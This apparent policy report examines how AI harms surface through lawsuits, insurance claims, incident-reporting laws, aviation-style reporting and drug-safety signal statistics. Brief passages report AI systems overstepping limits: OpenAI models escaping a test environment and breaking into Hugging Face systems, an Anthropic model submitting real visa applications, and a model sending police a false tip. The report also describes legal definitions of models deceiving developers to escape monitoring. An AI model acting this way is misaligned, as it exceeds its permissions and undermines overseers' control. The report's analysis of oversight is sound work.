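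A suit over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, has gone furthest in getting records released. The attack killed eight people and injured 27. OpenAI had removed one of the shooter's accounts in June 2025 for breaking its rules, but a second account stayed active. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed. The conversations could show how ChatGPT responded to one dangerous user, but not how often it responds to others the same way.

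OpenAI is also asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

The eight states, like Florida in June, instead mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. A state can generally seek penalties for misleading consumers without proving that the product caused any one person's illness, and its residents' arbitration agreements don't bind it. The complaints can therefore include harms that hardly anyone would sue over on their own, such as poor tax advice and damage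 to critical thinking. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

Even so, others noticed these problems before the states did. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving rogue AI agents. Discovery may produce more evidence, but it has only just become possible.

Lawsuits over AI harms might produce large settlements and expose internal research, as litigation over social media has. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states turned to OpenAI. In November 2025, a court filing in the wider litigation revealed Project Mercury, an internal Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook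 for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying the result, while Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

Someone investigating a raised-risk flaw needs an experiment like this, because it compares people with and without the product. But the mass litigation sped up only after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked other internal research in 2021, when parents had already been worried about social media for years.

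Discrimination law offers another way to address a harm spread across many people. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and received no offers. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue.

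None of those applicants could easily prove that they would otherwise have got the job. But discrimination law lets a plaintiff challenge a practice for its effect on a group, so statistics can form the core of the case. Mobley had also applied through the same software about a hundred times, so unlike most victims of a diffuse flaw, he had a series of examples of his own.

### What insurers can learn from driverless cars

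Insurers can measure the harms of automated driving better than those of any other form of AI. In 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues, from the driverless taxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and about 26 over the same distance. Because two claims is a small sample, the true injury figure for that distance could be as high as seven, which would still be little more than a quarter of the human rate.

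Fewer crashes may not mean fewer claims against manufacturers. Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) that the companies behind automated cars would probably pay a larger share of a smaller total. When a person is driving, the other side usually blames the driver, as people at first blamed Brooke Melton. When nobody is driving, they have to claim against the company. If one in 26 injury claims now involves a fault in the car, and both of Waymo's did, product claims would double from one to two while total injury claims fell by more than 90 per cent.

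This should make each crash more informative, especially since the car's sensors record it. However, a driverless taxi company may hold nearly all the claims about its own cars, so outsiders depend on it to share them. Di Lillo and colleagues had the data because Waymo took part in the study. State Farm, by contrast, could spot the Firestone pattern because it insured a fifth of American cars, of various makes.

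Chatbots lack most of what makes this comparison possible. Drivers must carry insurance, crashes leave wreckage, and insurers know roughly how many miles people drive. Like State Farm, a health insurer that pays to treat a bad drug interaction has reason to recover its money from whoever was at fault, but it would first have to ask whether the patient had taken a chatbot's advice.

Some business insurers are trying to avoid covering losses caused by AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry that copies of an AI system share the same faults, which also makes those faults hard to spot. An executive at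 the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million at one company, but not a single mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

If a policy excludes AI-related losses, the business bears them and the insurer has little reason to find out what went wrong. But the insurer still has a reason to establish whether AI was involved, because that determines whether it has to pay, so exclusions could at least lead insurers to label such claims.

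Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Lior names Munich Re and Vouch, and expects insurers to learn enough from claims to set accurate premiums and advise customers on preventing losses. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Someone therefore has to measure the tool's performance, which most deployers don't do. But a flaw that the initial assessment missed would not count as a decline in performance.

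### Would it matter if lawsuits faded away?

Some scholars think society would lose little without product liability lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, reported in 2010 that for every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. They argued that customers and regulators already push the makers of widely sold products to be careful, so lawsuits add little safety. Liability costs for small-aircraft makers rose about ninefold between 1976 and 1986, but fatal accidents fell no faster than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from two a year to 217 a year within a decade, but the vaccine stayed the same.

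There are few of these studies, and other things changed during the years they cover. One, on cars, found that liability had never been necessary for a safety improvement but might have hastened some. That fits the GM ignition switch case, where the lawsuit probably brought the recall forward. The defect came to light four years after Polinsky and Shavell wrote, in the kind of product where they expected lawsuits to matter least, one with millions of users and a dedicated regulator.

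Polinsky and Shavell also make an exception that covers many of the AI harms discussed here. Customers may know little about the risks of even a popular product if the harm is small, infrequent, slow to appear or hard to trace to its source. Market pressure is then weak, and lawsuits might do some good, but such harms are hard to sue over for the same reasons.

R Street objects that lawsuits are a poor source of information. They cover an unrepresentative selection of harms and often end in confidential settlements. They also arrive years late, when the developer may have replaced the model several times. The Character.AI cases support part of this objection, since they settled before trial. R Street would rather have testing, disclosure and shared incident reports, with the courts dealing with serious misconduct. But companies have often kept quiet about defects until a court forced disclosure,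 and a voluntary scheme would have to overcome the same reluctance.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell himself gave a reason to prefer liability for improbable harms: courts cost money mainly when someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. Inspecting every AI product for flaws that injure ten people in 100 million could cost far more than ten lawsuits. A developer that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

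But the developer must expect to pay. If only 1.8 per cent of injuries lead to a suit, as in the earlier example, damages would have to be about 56 times the victim's loss to make up for the victims who don't sue. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Very large harms create another problem, because a company worth $5 billion can't pay for $200 billion of damage.

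Liability can even discourage a developer from looking for flaws. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's research into its product's dangers can later help a plaintiff prove the company knew about them. Legislatures could respond by increasing damages against developers that failed to look for a harm, failed to disclose it, or did not hire independent investigators. This might work well for flaws that eventually lead to a successful suit, but developers would still have little to fear from flaws that nobody sues over.

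### Which flaws courts still reach

Courts can still address a rare but severe flaw when the injury is physical and evidence connects it to the product. In the suicide cases, that evidence was often the conversation itself, which families found on a phone or computer. A patient who falls ill weeks after following a chatbot's dosing advice may leave the same kind of record, but nobody has the same reason to look for it.

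Flaws that cause each person only a small loss rarely lead to private lawsuits if the terms of service require arbitration. A state can still act if someone has noticed the loss and complained.

Flaws that raise the risk of an existing harm are the hardest to address through courts and insurers, though it may not be impossible. Suicide was already common before chatbots, so statistics can seldom show that a chatbot caused a particular death. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged the suicide is much stronger evidence. If the same tendency does milder harm to many other users, courts may only ever see the few cases with such a transcript, but those cases can give a state or a researcher a reason to look for the rest.

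## Getting people and companies to report failures

Anyone who notices a problem can spend a few minutes reporting it, even if nobody has lost enough to sue, so reports could reveal flaws that never reach court. But most people who notice a problem tell nobody, and the laws that require AI developers to report failures mainly cover disasters.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to identify what the designers of a reporting system have to decide: its purpose, who reports and to whom, which events count, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

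These decisions constrain one another. A government can fairly punish a company for failing to report only if the company could tell that it had to, so compulsory systems tend to have clear triggers, such as a death. A voluntary system can accept vaguer concerns, but people need a reason to take part. A regulator can act on the reports it receives, which may also make people reluctant to submit them. Full anonymity protects reporters but prevents anyone from contacting them to ask what happened.

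Definitions of "incident" also vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act does not require anyone to report other kinds.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The plane hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), but had no system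 for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. It soon realised that pilots who reported their mistakes would be admitting them to the agency that could suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not police pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, funded largely by the FAA.

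Anyone can send NASA an aviation safety report. The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the strip back, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that might identify the people involved, puts the most useful reports in a public database and destroys the originals. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

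The returned strip matters because it is the pilot's proof of having reported. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
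- the pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents aren't confidential either, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so a passenger can still sue.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of that month's reports. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but a warning is sometimes enough. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

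NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented, but it can point to particular changes. The 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from distractions at critical moments of a flight, drew heavily on ASRS reports.

The mistake over Dulles was systematic in a sense, because the same procedure misled two crews. A flaw in an AI model can mislead far more people in the same way. But pilots know what a normal approach looks like and can protect their licences by reporting a mistake, while most chatbot users lack the expertise to notice one and have no penalty to avoid by reporting it.

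### Why most drug reactions go unreported

When people gain little by reporting failures, many failures go unreported, as medicine shows. Much of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they reach the market, relies on spontaneous reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients who suspect that a drug has done harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated how many reactions went unreported. The median estimate was 94 per cent, and the middle half ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, so the problem was widespread. In several of the hospital studies, doctors failed to report serious reactions almost as often as mild ones.

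*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed studies of why health professionals fail to report these reactions. In nearly all the studies, health professionals believed that they needed to report only severe reactions. Many also lacked time, feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, or thought that one case could add nothing to medical knowledge. *Factors Affecting Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Al Dweik and colleagues, 2017) found that many patients don't know that they can report, find the forms difficult or never hear back.

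These reasons would apply at least as strongly to AI. A doctor who doubts that one case matters would be especially wrong about a chatbot, because every copy of the model may give the same advice. Doctors also learn to suspect a new pill when a patient falls ill, but nobody has taught them to suspect a chatbot.

Even so, reporting at the rate found for drugs would be a large improvement on waiting for lawsuits. If people reported 6 per cent of the imaginary assistant's ten serious injuries a year, there would be 0.6 reports a year, compared with 0.18 lawsuits. The chance of at least two reports within five years would be 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for at least two lawsuits. This assumes that all the reports reach the same place and that somebody there connects them.

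### What AI developers must report

California and the EU already require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents. New York will soon have a similar rule. The US federal government has so far only asked developers to report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophe, certain deaths or injuries, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to an appropriate authority | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
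| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from the office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases | National authorities | No routine publication | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
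| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | No routine publication | In force since August 2025; code voluntary |
| US federal process | Loss of control over an agent, near misses, breaches | "Immediately", according to the White House task force | Federal agencies | Companies encouraged to share | Voluntary |

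SB 53 covers developers of very large models and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". In the first, someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person is injured or killed as a result. In the second, the developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone. In the third, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The fourth is a catastrophe itself, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

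California's threshold for reporting AI incidents is high. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

The EU has two reporting duties. One is for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They would have to report a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An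 amendment to the AI Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The other duty, which already applies, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a code of practice that developers can choose to sign does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission accepts following the code as a way to show compliance. Developers still have to use some judgement because, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, the criteria for a serious incident remain partly unspecified.

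OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report it but may not cover similar incidents in the future.

The American federal process began with a case in which Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported this to the government itself. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, then warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day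 clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, which makes the federal definition broader than California's in this respect. The visa applications would probably qualify as a control incident.

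But the practices have no legal force. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies still decide how, when and what to report. In December, six large AI companies agreed with the task force on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up safety teams. None of the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) concerns incident reporting.

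### Which flaws fall below the thresholds

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require a report on the assistant that injures ten people a year with wrong answers about doses. Each incident injures one person, far short of the 50 needed in a single incident, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control over the model. The federal practices wouldn't cover it either, because they are about agents that exceed their instructions.

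The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models fits this rare severe flaw better, since serious harm to one person's health can be enough to trigger it. But a developer can't report an injury it doesn't know about. Under the earlier guesses, victims or doctors would trace only 0.6 injuries a year to the assistant, and they might not tell the developer about those.

A small-loss flaw is even less likely to qualify. The assistant's $2 losses add up to $200 million, which is below California's $1 billion threshold and does not come from a single incident. Under the EU's high-risk rules, companies must report a "widespread infringement" within two days, and the definition quoted in the Commission's draft guidance includes harm to people's "collective interests" in at least three member states. Of these laws, this comes closest to describing a small-loss flaw. But a retailer's refund agent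 is probably not a high-risk system, so the rule would not help its customers.

Flaws that only raise the risk of harm are harder to classify. The EU's code of practice counts mental as well as physical harm, so a developer could have to report a chatbot that drove a user into severe depression. But if the chatbot only made depression slightly more common, the developer could look at every case individually and find nothing it had to report. It is unclear whether a statistical result, such as a study by the developer that found the 50,000 extra cases, would count as an "incident".

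Discrimination is an exception. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights will count as a serious incident. Software that made older applicants slightly less likely to get a job could then trigger a report, even if no applicant could prove they would otherwise have been hired.

There is a reasonable case for high thresholds. No agency could read a separate report on each of the 4 million harmful chatbot responses that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025, and a company writing them would have less time to fix the problem. The thresholds also reflect legislators' concerns, and the industry has similar priorities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological and cyber misuse and loss of control.

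As an alternative to lowering the thresholds, developers could file regular totals for less serious harms, as drug companies do in periodic safety reports and carmakers do in early-warning reports. For a flaw that costs each affected customer a small amount, such as fifty cents, a total would be much more useful than a report on one customer's loss.

### Reports from users and outside researchers

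Laws that depend on developers to report failures also miss failures that developers don't see. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers and the companies that AI agents had broken into, as well as from developers' announcements.

Developers see the least of how a model behaves when they release its weights for anyone to download, because the conversations then take place on other people's computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents therefore need independent incident reporting. The paper cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No single company could notice every failure of such a model.

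Existing rules give outsiders some ways to report failures. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. Companies that sign the EU's code agree to make it easier for users and others to report serious incidents. But both cover only serious events, so a user whose refund was fifty cents short has no obvious place to report it except to the retailer.

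A button in the chatbot for reporting a bad answer would be simpler, and users could press it as soon as they noticed something wrong. The report would include the conversation, so nobody would have to reconstruct it from memory. Of the three kinds of flaw, the button would help most with small losses that users can check. The 2,000 or so people who might trace the $2 loss to the assistant would find pressing a button much easier than suing.

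However, these reports would go only to the developer, just as United warned only its own pilots about Dulles. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a report about one may be relevant to all the others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way to send each report to every developer it might concern. Many companies' terms of service forbid the sort of testing that finds flaws, so the paper also calls on companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith.

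Unlike injured users, outside researchers can test for a suspected flaw before anyone is hurt. But they are unlikely to find a dangerous pair of drugs that nobody suspects, and they cannot detect a raised risk of depression from test conversations. Users won't notice the raised risk either, though their reports might help researchers choose which complaints to study.

### Counting near misses

Near misses are useful because there are many more of them than injuries. Suppose pharmacists and patients catch 99 of every 100 dangerous doses that the assistant recommends. Ten injuries a year would then mean about 990 near misses. If people reported only one in a hundred near misses, there would still be about ten reports a year. At the reporting rate found for drugs, the ten injuries would produce only 0.6 reports a year. A pharmacist who has just caught a mistake also knows what was wrong with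 the advice, whereas a doctor treating the patient a week later may never learn that the assistant was involved.

The real ratio is unknown, and near-miss reports are biased because people can report only the mistakes they catch. The most deceptive advice would therefore be missing. The method also doesn't work for every flaw. A refund that is fifty cents short has already caused a loss, so it isn't a near miss, and it is hard to say what would count as a near miss for depression.

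GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses, including those in training and in a company's internal use of its models. The federal practices define near misses only for loss of control, as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A wrong dose caught by a pharmacist would not count. ASRS is broader. It accepts reports of almost anything that someone thinks might affect safety, and its analysts sort them.

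### Safe harbours and accountability

A more candid incident report is more useful to someone suing the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that a good report may include what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to write as little as possible.

A safe harbour is a promise to waive or reduce punishment for those who report failures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests protecting developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. If the scheme is voluntary, it suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. GovAI would start with pilot schemes.

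At a meeting on 12 November, a White House task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cybersecurity for at least 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. An unnamed official said that the old standards for taking action could deter companies from sharing information, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). A month earlier, the same task force had threatened companies that did not report.

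This offer may not be worth much. Pilots value the FAA's waiver because the FAA can suspend them, but no federal rule yet requires AI developers to report control incidents. Advice to federal agencies also can't stop a state or an injured family from suing, and a candid report would damage a developer most in those lawsuits.

Critics of safe harbours worry that companies could escape responsibility by reporting their own failures. If General Motors had filed a confidential report on its ignition switch in 2007 that shielded it from lawsuits, the Meltons might have had no case and the public might have waited longer for a recall.

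The FAA's waiver would not have protected GM, because it excludes accidents and people had already died. GM had known about the stalling since 2004, so it would also have missed any ten-day deadline. An AI safe harbour could have similar limits. It could also keep the report itself out of court while leaving the company's emails, test results and logs open to discovery. Lance Cooper would have lost little evidence under such a rule, because his came from GM's internal documents and the switches themselves.

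The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because the FAA forgives pilots, whose honest mistakes may reveal faults in procedures that others designed, while an AI developer designed the faulty product and profits from it. Forgiving the developer removes some of the pressure to make the product safer, so it seems wiser to waive penalties only for the original failure and still penalize companies that report a flaw but don't correct it.

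The closer equivalent of the pilot is the engineer who notices a model misbehaving. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but an engineer who found that refunds were fifty cents short would need broader protection.

A safe harbour also needs a deadline that doesn't reward companies for failing to look for problems. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If the deadline ran only from the day of detection, this report would have counted as prompt. The FAA's ten-day deadline can also run from when the pilot should have known, and the same wording would give AI developers a reason to check their models' behaviour.

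## Finding a pattern in the reports

A single report of a failure can look like bad luck, so somebody has to notice that it resembles others. Samuel Boyden did this for Firestone's tyres by searching State Farm's files, and found 21 cases. Drug regulators have far too many reports to work that way. Three large databases held about 32 million by the end of 2021 (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023, *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*). Regulators therefore use statistics to look for a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a product may cause harm and deserves investigation.

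### Comparing one product's reports with the rest

A widely used statistic is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = share of the product's reports that mention the harm / share of other products' reports that mention it

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on one drug and 100,000 on all the others. An unusual kind of blood clot appears in 10 of the drug's reports and in 20 of the rest:

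(10 / 1,000) / (20 / 100,000) = 1% / 0.02% = 50

Headaches are much more common. They appear in 105 of the drug's reports and in 10,000 of the rest:

(105 / 1,000) / (10,000 / 100,000) = 10.5% / 10% = 1.05

Analysts usually want a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-squared value that high less than one time in 20. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan, uses these thresholds and adds a correction for testing many drugs and harms at once.

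The clot passes easily with only ten reports, because its ratio has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 23 to 107. The interval for headaches runs from 0.88 to 1.26, which includes 1, the value for no difference. With about 17,000 reports on the drug in the same proportions, the headaches would pass the chi-squared test, but their ratio would still be 1.05. Lowering the ratio threshold to 1.05 would flag a huge number of harmless products, because small differences in who reports, and why, can change a share by a twentieth. A raised-risk flaw like the imaginary assistant's, which made depression 5 per cent more common, would therefore be very hard to find this way.

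A rare severe flaw has a high enough ratio but may take years to produce three reports. At the assistant's estimated 0.6 reports a year, the third report would arrive after five years on average. Ten near-miss reports a year would cut the wait to under four months.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested whether the ratio would have helped in past cases by applying it to old reports on problems that regulators later investigated, as described in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010). According to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, the screening could have detected about 54 per cent of the safety problems earlier than routine monitoring did. For the rest, routine methods such as reading case reports and reviewing trials were at least as quick.

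### What the ratio can hide or invent

The ratio compares reports and does not directly measure risk. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, point out that databases of spontaneous reports lack a reliable count of the people who took a drug. Nobody can therefore work out from the reports alone how often the drug causes harm. The ratio can also miss a product that makes every kind of harm more common. If a new version of a chatbot tripled the rate of every kind of harm, and reports of each tripled too, each harm would keep the same share of the reports and the ratios would not change.

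Reports on one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect called masking. In the clot example, suppose a rival drug becomes notorious for the same clot and attracts 1,000 reports of it. The clot's share of reports on the other drugs rises to 1,020 out of 101,000, or about 1 per cent, and the first drug's ratio falls from 50 to 0.99. The first drug no longer produces a signal, although it is as dangerous as before.

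Reports on COVID-19 vaccines had a similar effect during the pandemic. In 2021, they made up 49 per cent of all new reports in the World Health Organization's database. Montes-Grajales and colleagues found that 387 drugs had a signal for headache when they calculated the ratios without the vaccine reports, but only 221 did when they included them. The main American drug database was almost unaffected because the United States collects vaccine reports separately.

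AI models could mask one another's flaws because they share so many errors. If several assistants recommend the same dangerous dose, the reports on each one raise the share that the others are compared with, so all their ratios move towards 1. Analysts of drug reports often prefer to compare a drug with others for the same illness, since this removes some false alarms. For example, one group of diabetes drugs had a signal for sudden kidney injury, but Hammad and colleagues note that it disappeared in a comparison with alternative treatments. Later studies suggested that the drugs might even protect the kidneys. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare an assistant with its rivals, but this hides any flaw they share. Analysts would also need a broader comparison, perhaps with other sources of medical advice.

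News coverage, lawsuits and warnings from regulators can also prompt people to report things they would otherwise have ignored, as Firestone's customers did after a television station reported on the tyres. Publicity can change who reports as well. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* found that people outside the health professions sent 57 per cent of the European reports on COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, compared with 33 per cent for other vaccines. After the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, reports about self-harm might rise only because more people had read about the problem.

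Signals are therefore often false. Early analyses linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the nerve disease ALS, but an investigation by the US Food and Drug Administration and later studies found no increase in risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked for follow-up research on 56 newly published signals involving 24 drugs and found no study that confirmed any of them. Most had received no further attention, so nobody knows how many were real.

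Loke and colleagues also describe two attempts to check such ratios against better evidence. One compared the ratios for 125 side effects of randomly chosen drugs with the results of systematic reviews and found only a weak correlation. The other found a good match with observational studies, but it used 15 reactions that were already established well enough for European regulators to have acted on them. The ratio seems to work better for real, large harms than for deciding which of many suspicions to believe.

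Someone has to investigate the suspicions, and there can be many. According to *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals*, the EMA processed about 1.7 million reports on COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 and identified more than 900 potential signals.

### Two vaccines with rare and recognisable harms

Spontaneous reports work best when a harm is so unusual that a few cases stand out. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national vaccine database had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of a baby's bowel slides into another and blocks it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

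The 15 reported cases were about as many as chance would have produced within a week of vaccination, given the number of doses. But 12 of the 15 babies had fallen ill within a week, and officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see. Five cases had also occurred among roughly 10,000 vaccinated babies in trials, so the CDC already had a reason to watch for this illness. Larger studies later put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated babies.

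The response to the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine was even faster. On 13 April 2021, American health officials recommended pausing its use after six reports among more than 6.8 million doses, or about one per 1.1 million. The reports described clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Clots and low platelets rarely occur together, and European doctors had already described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Ten days later, with 15 confirmed cases among nearly 8 million doses, officials let vaccination resume with a warning.

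In both cases doctors knew the patient had recently received a vaccine, and the illness began soon enough afterwards to raise suspicion. Few doctors would know that a patient had taken a chatbot's advice.

### How a car-safety regulator missed the pattern

After the Firestone recall, Congress passed a law that let NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, require early-warning reports from manufacturers. Every quarter, carmakers have to send counts of warranty claims, customer complaints, property damage claims and field reports, and information on each claim of death or injury. Firestone had kept this sort of data to itself. But when the government's auditors examined the system after the General Motors ignition-switch recalls, they found that the regulator could make little use of the data.

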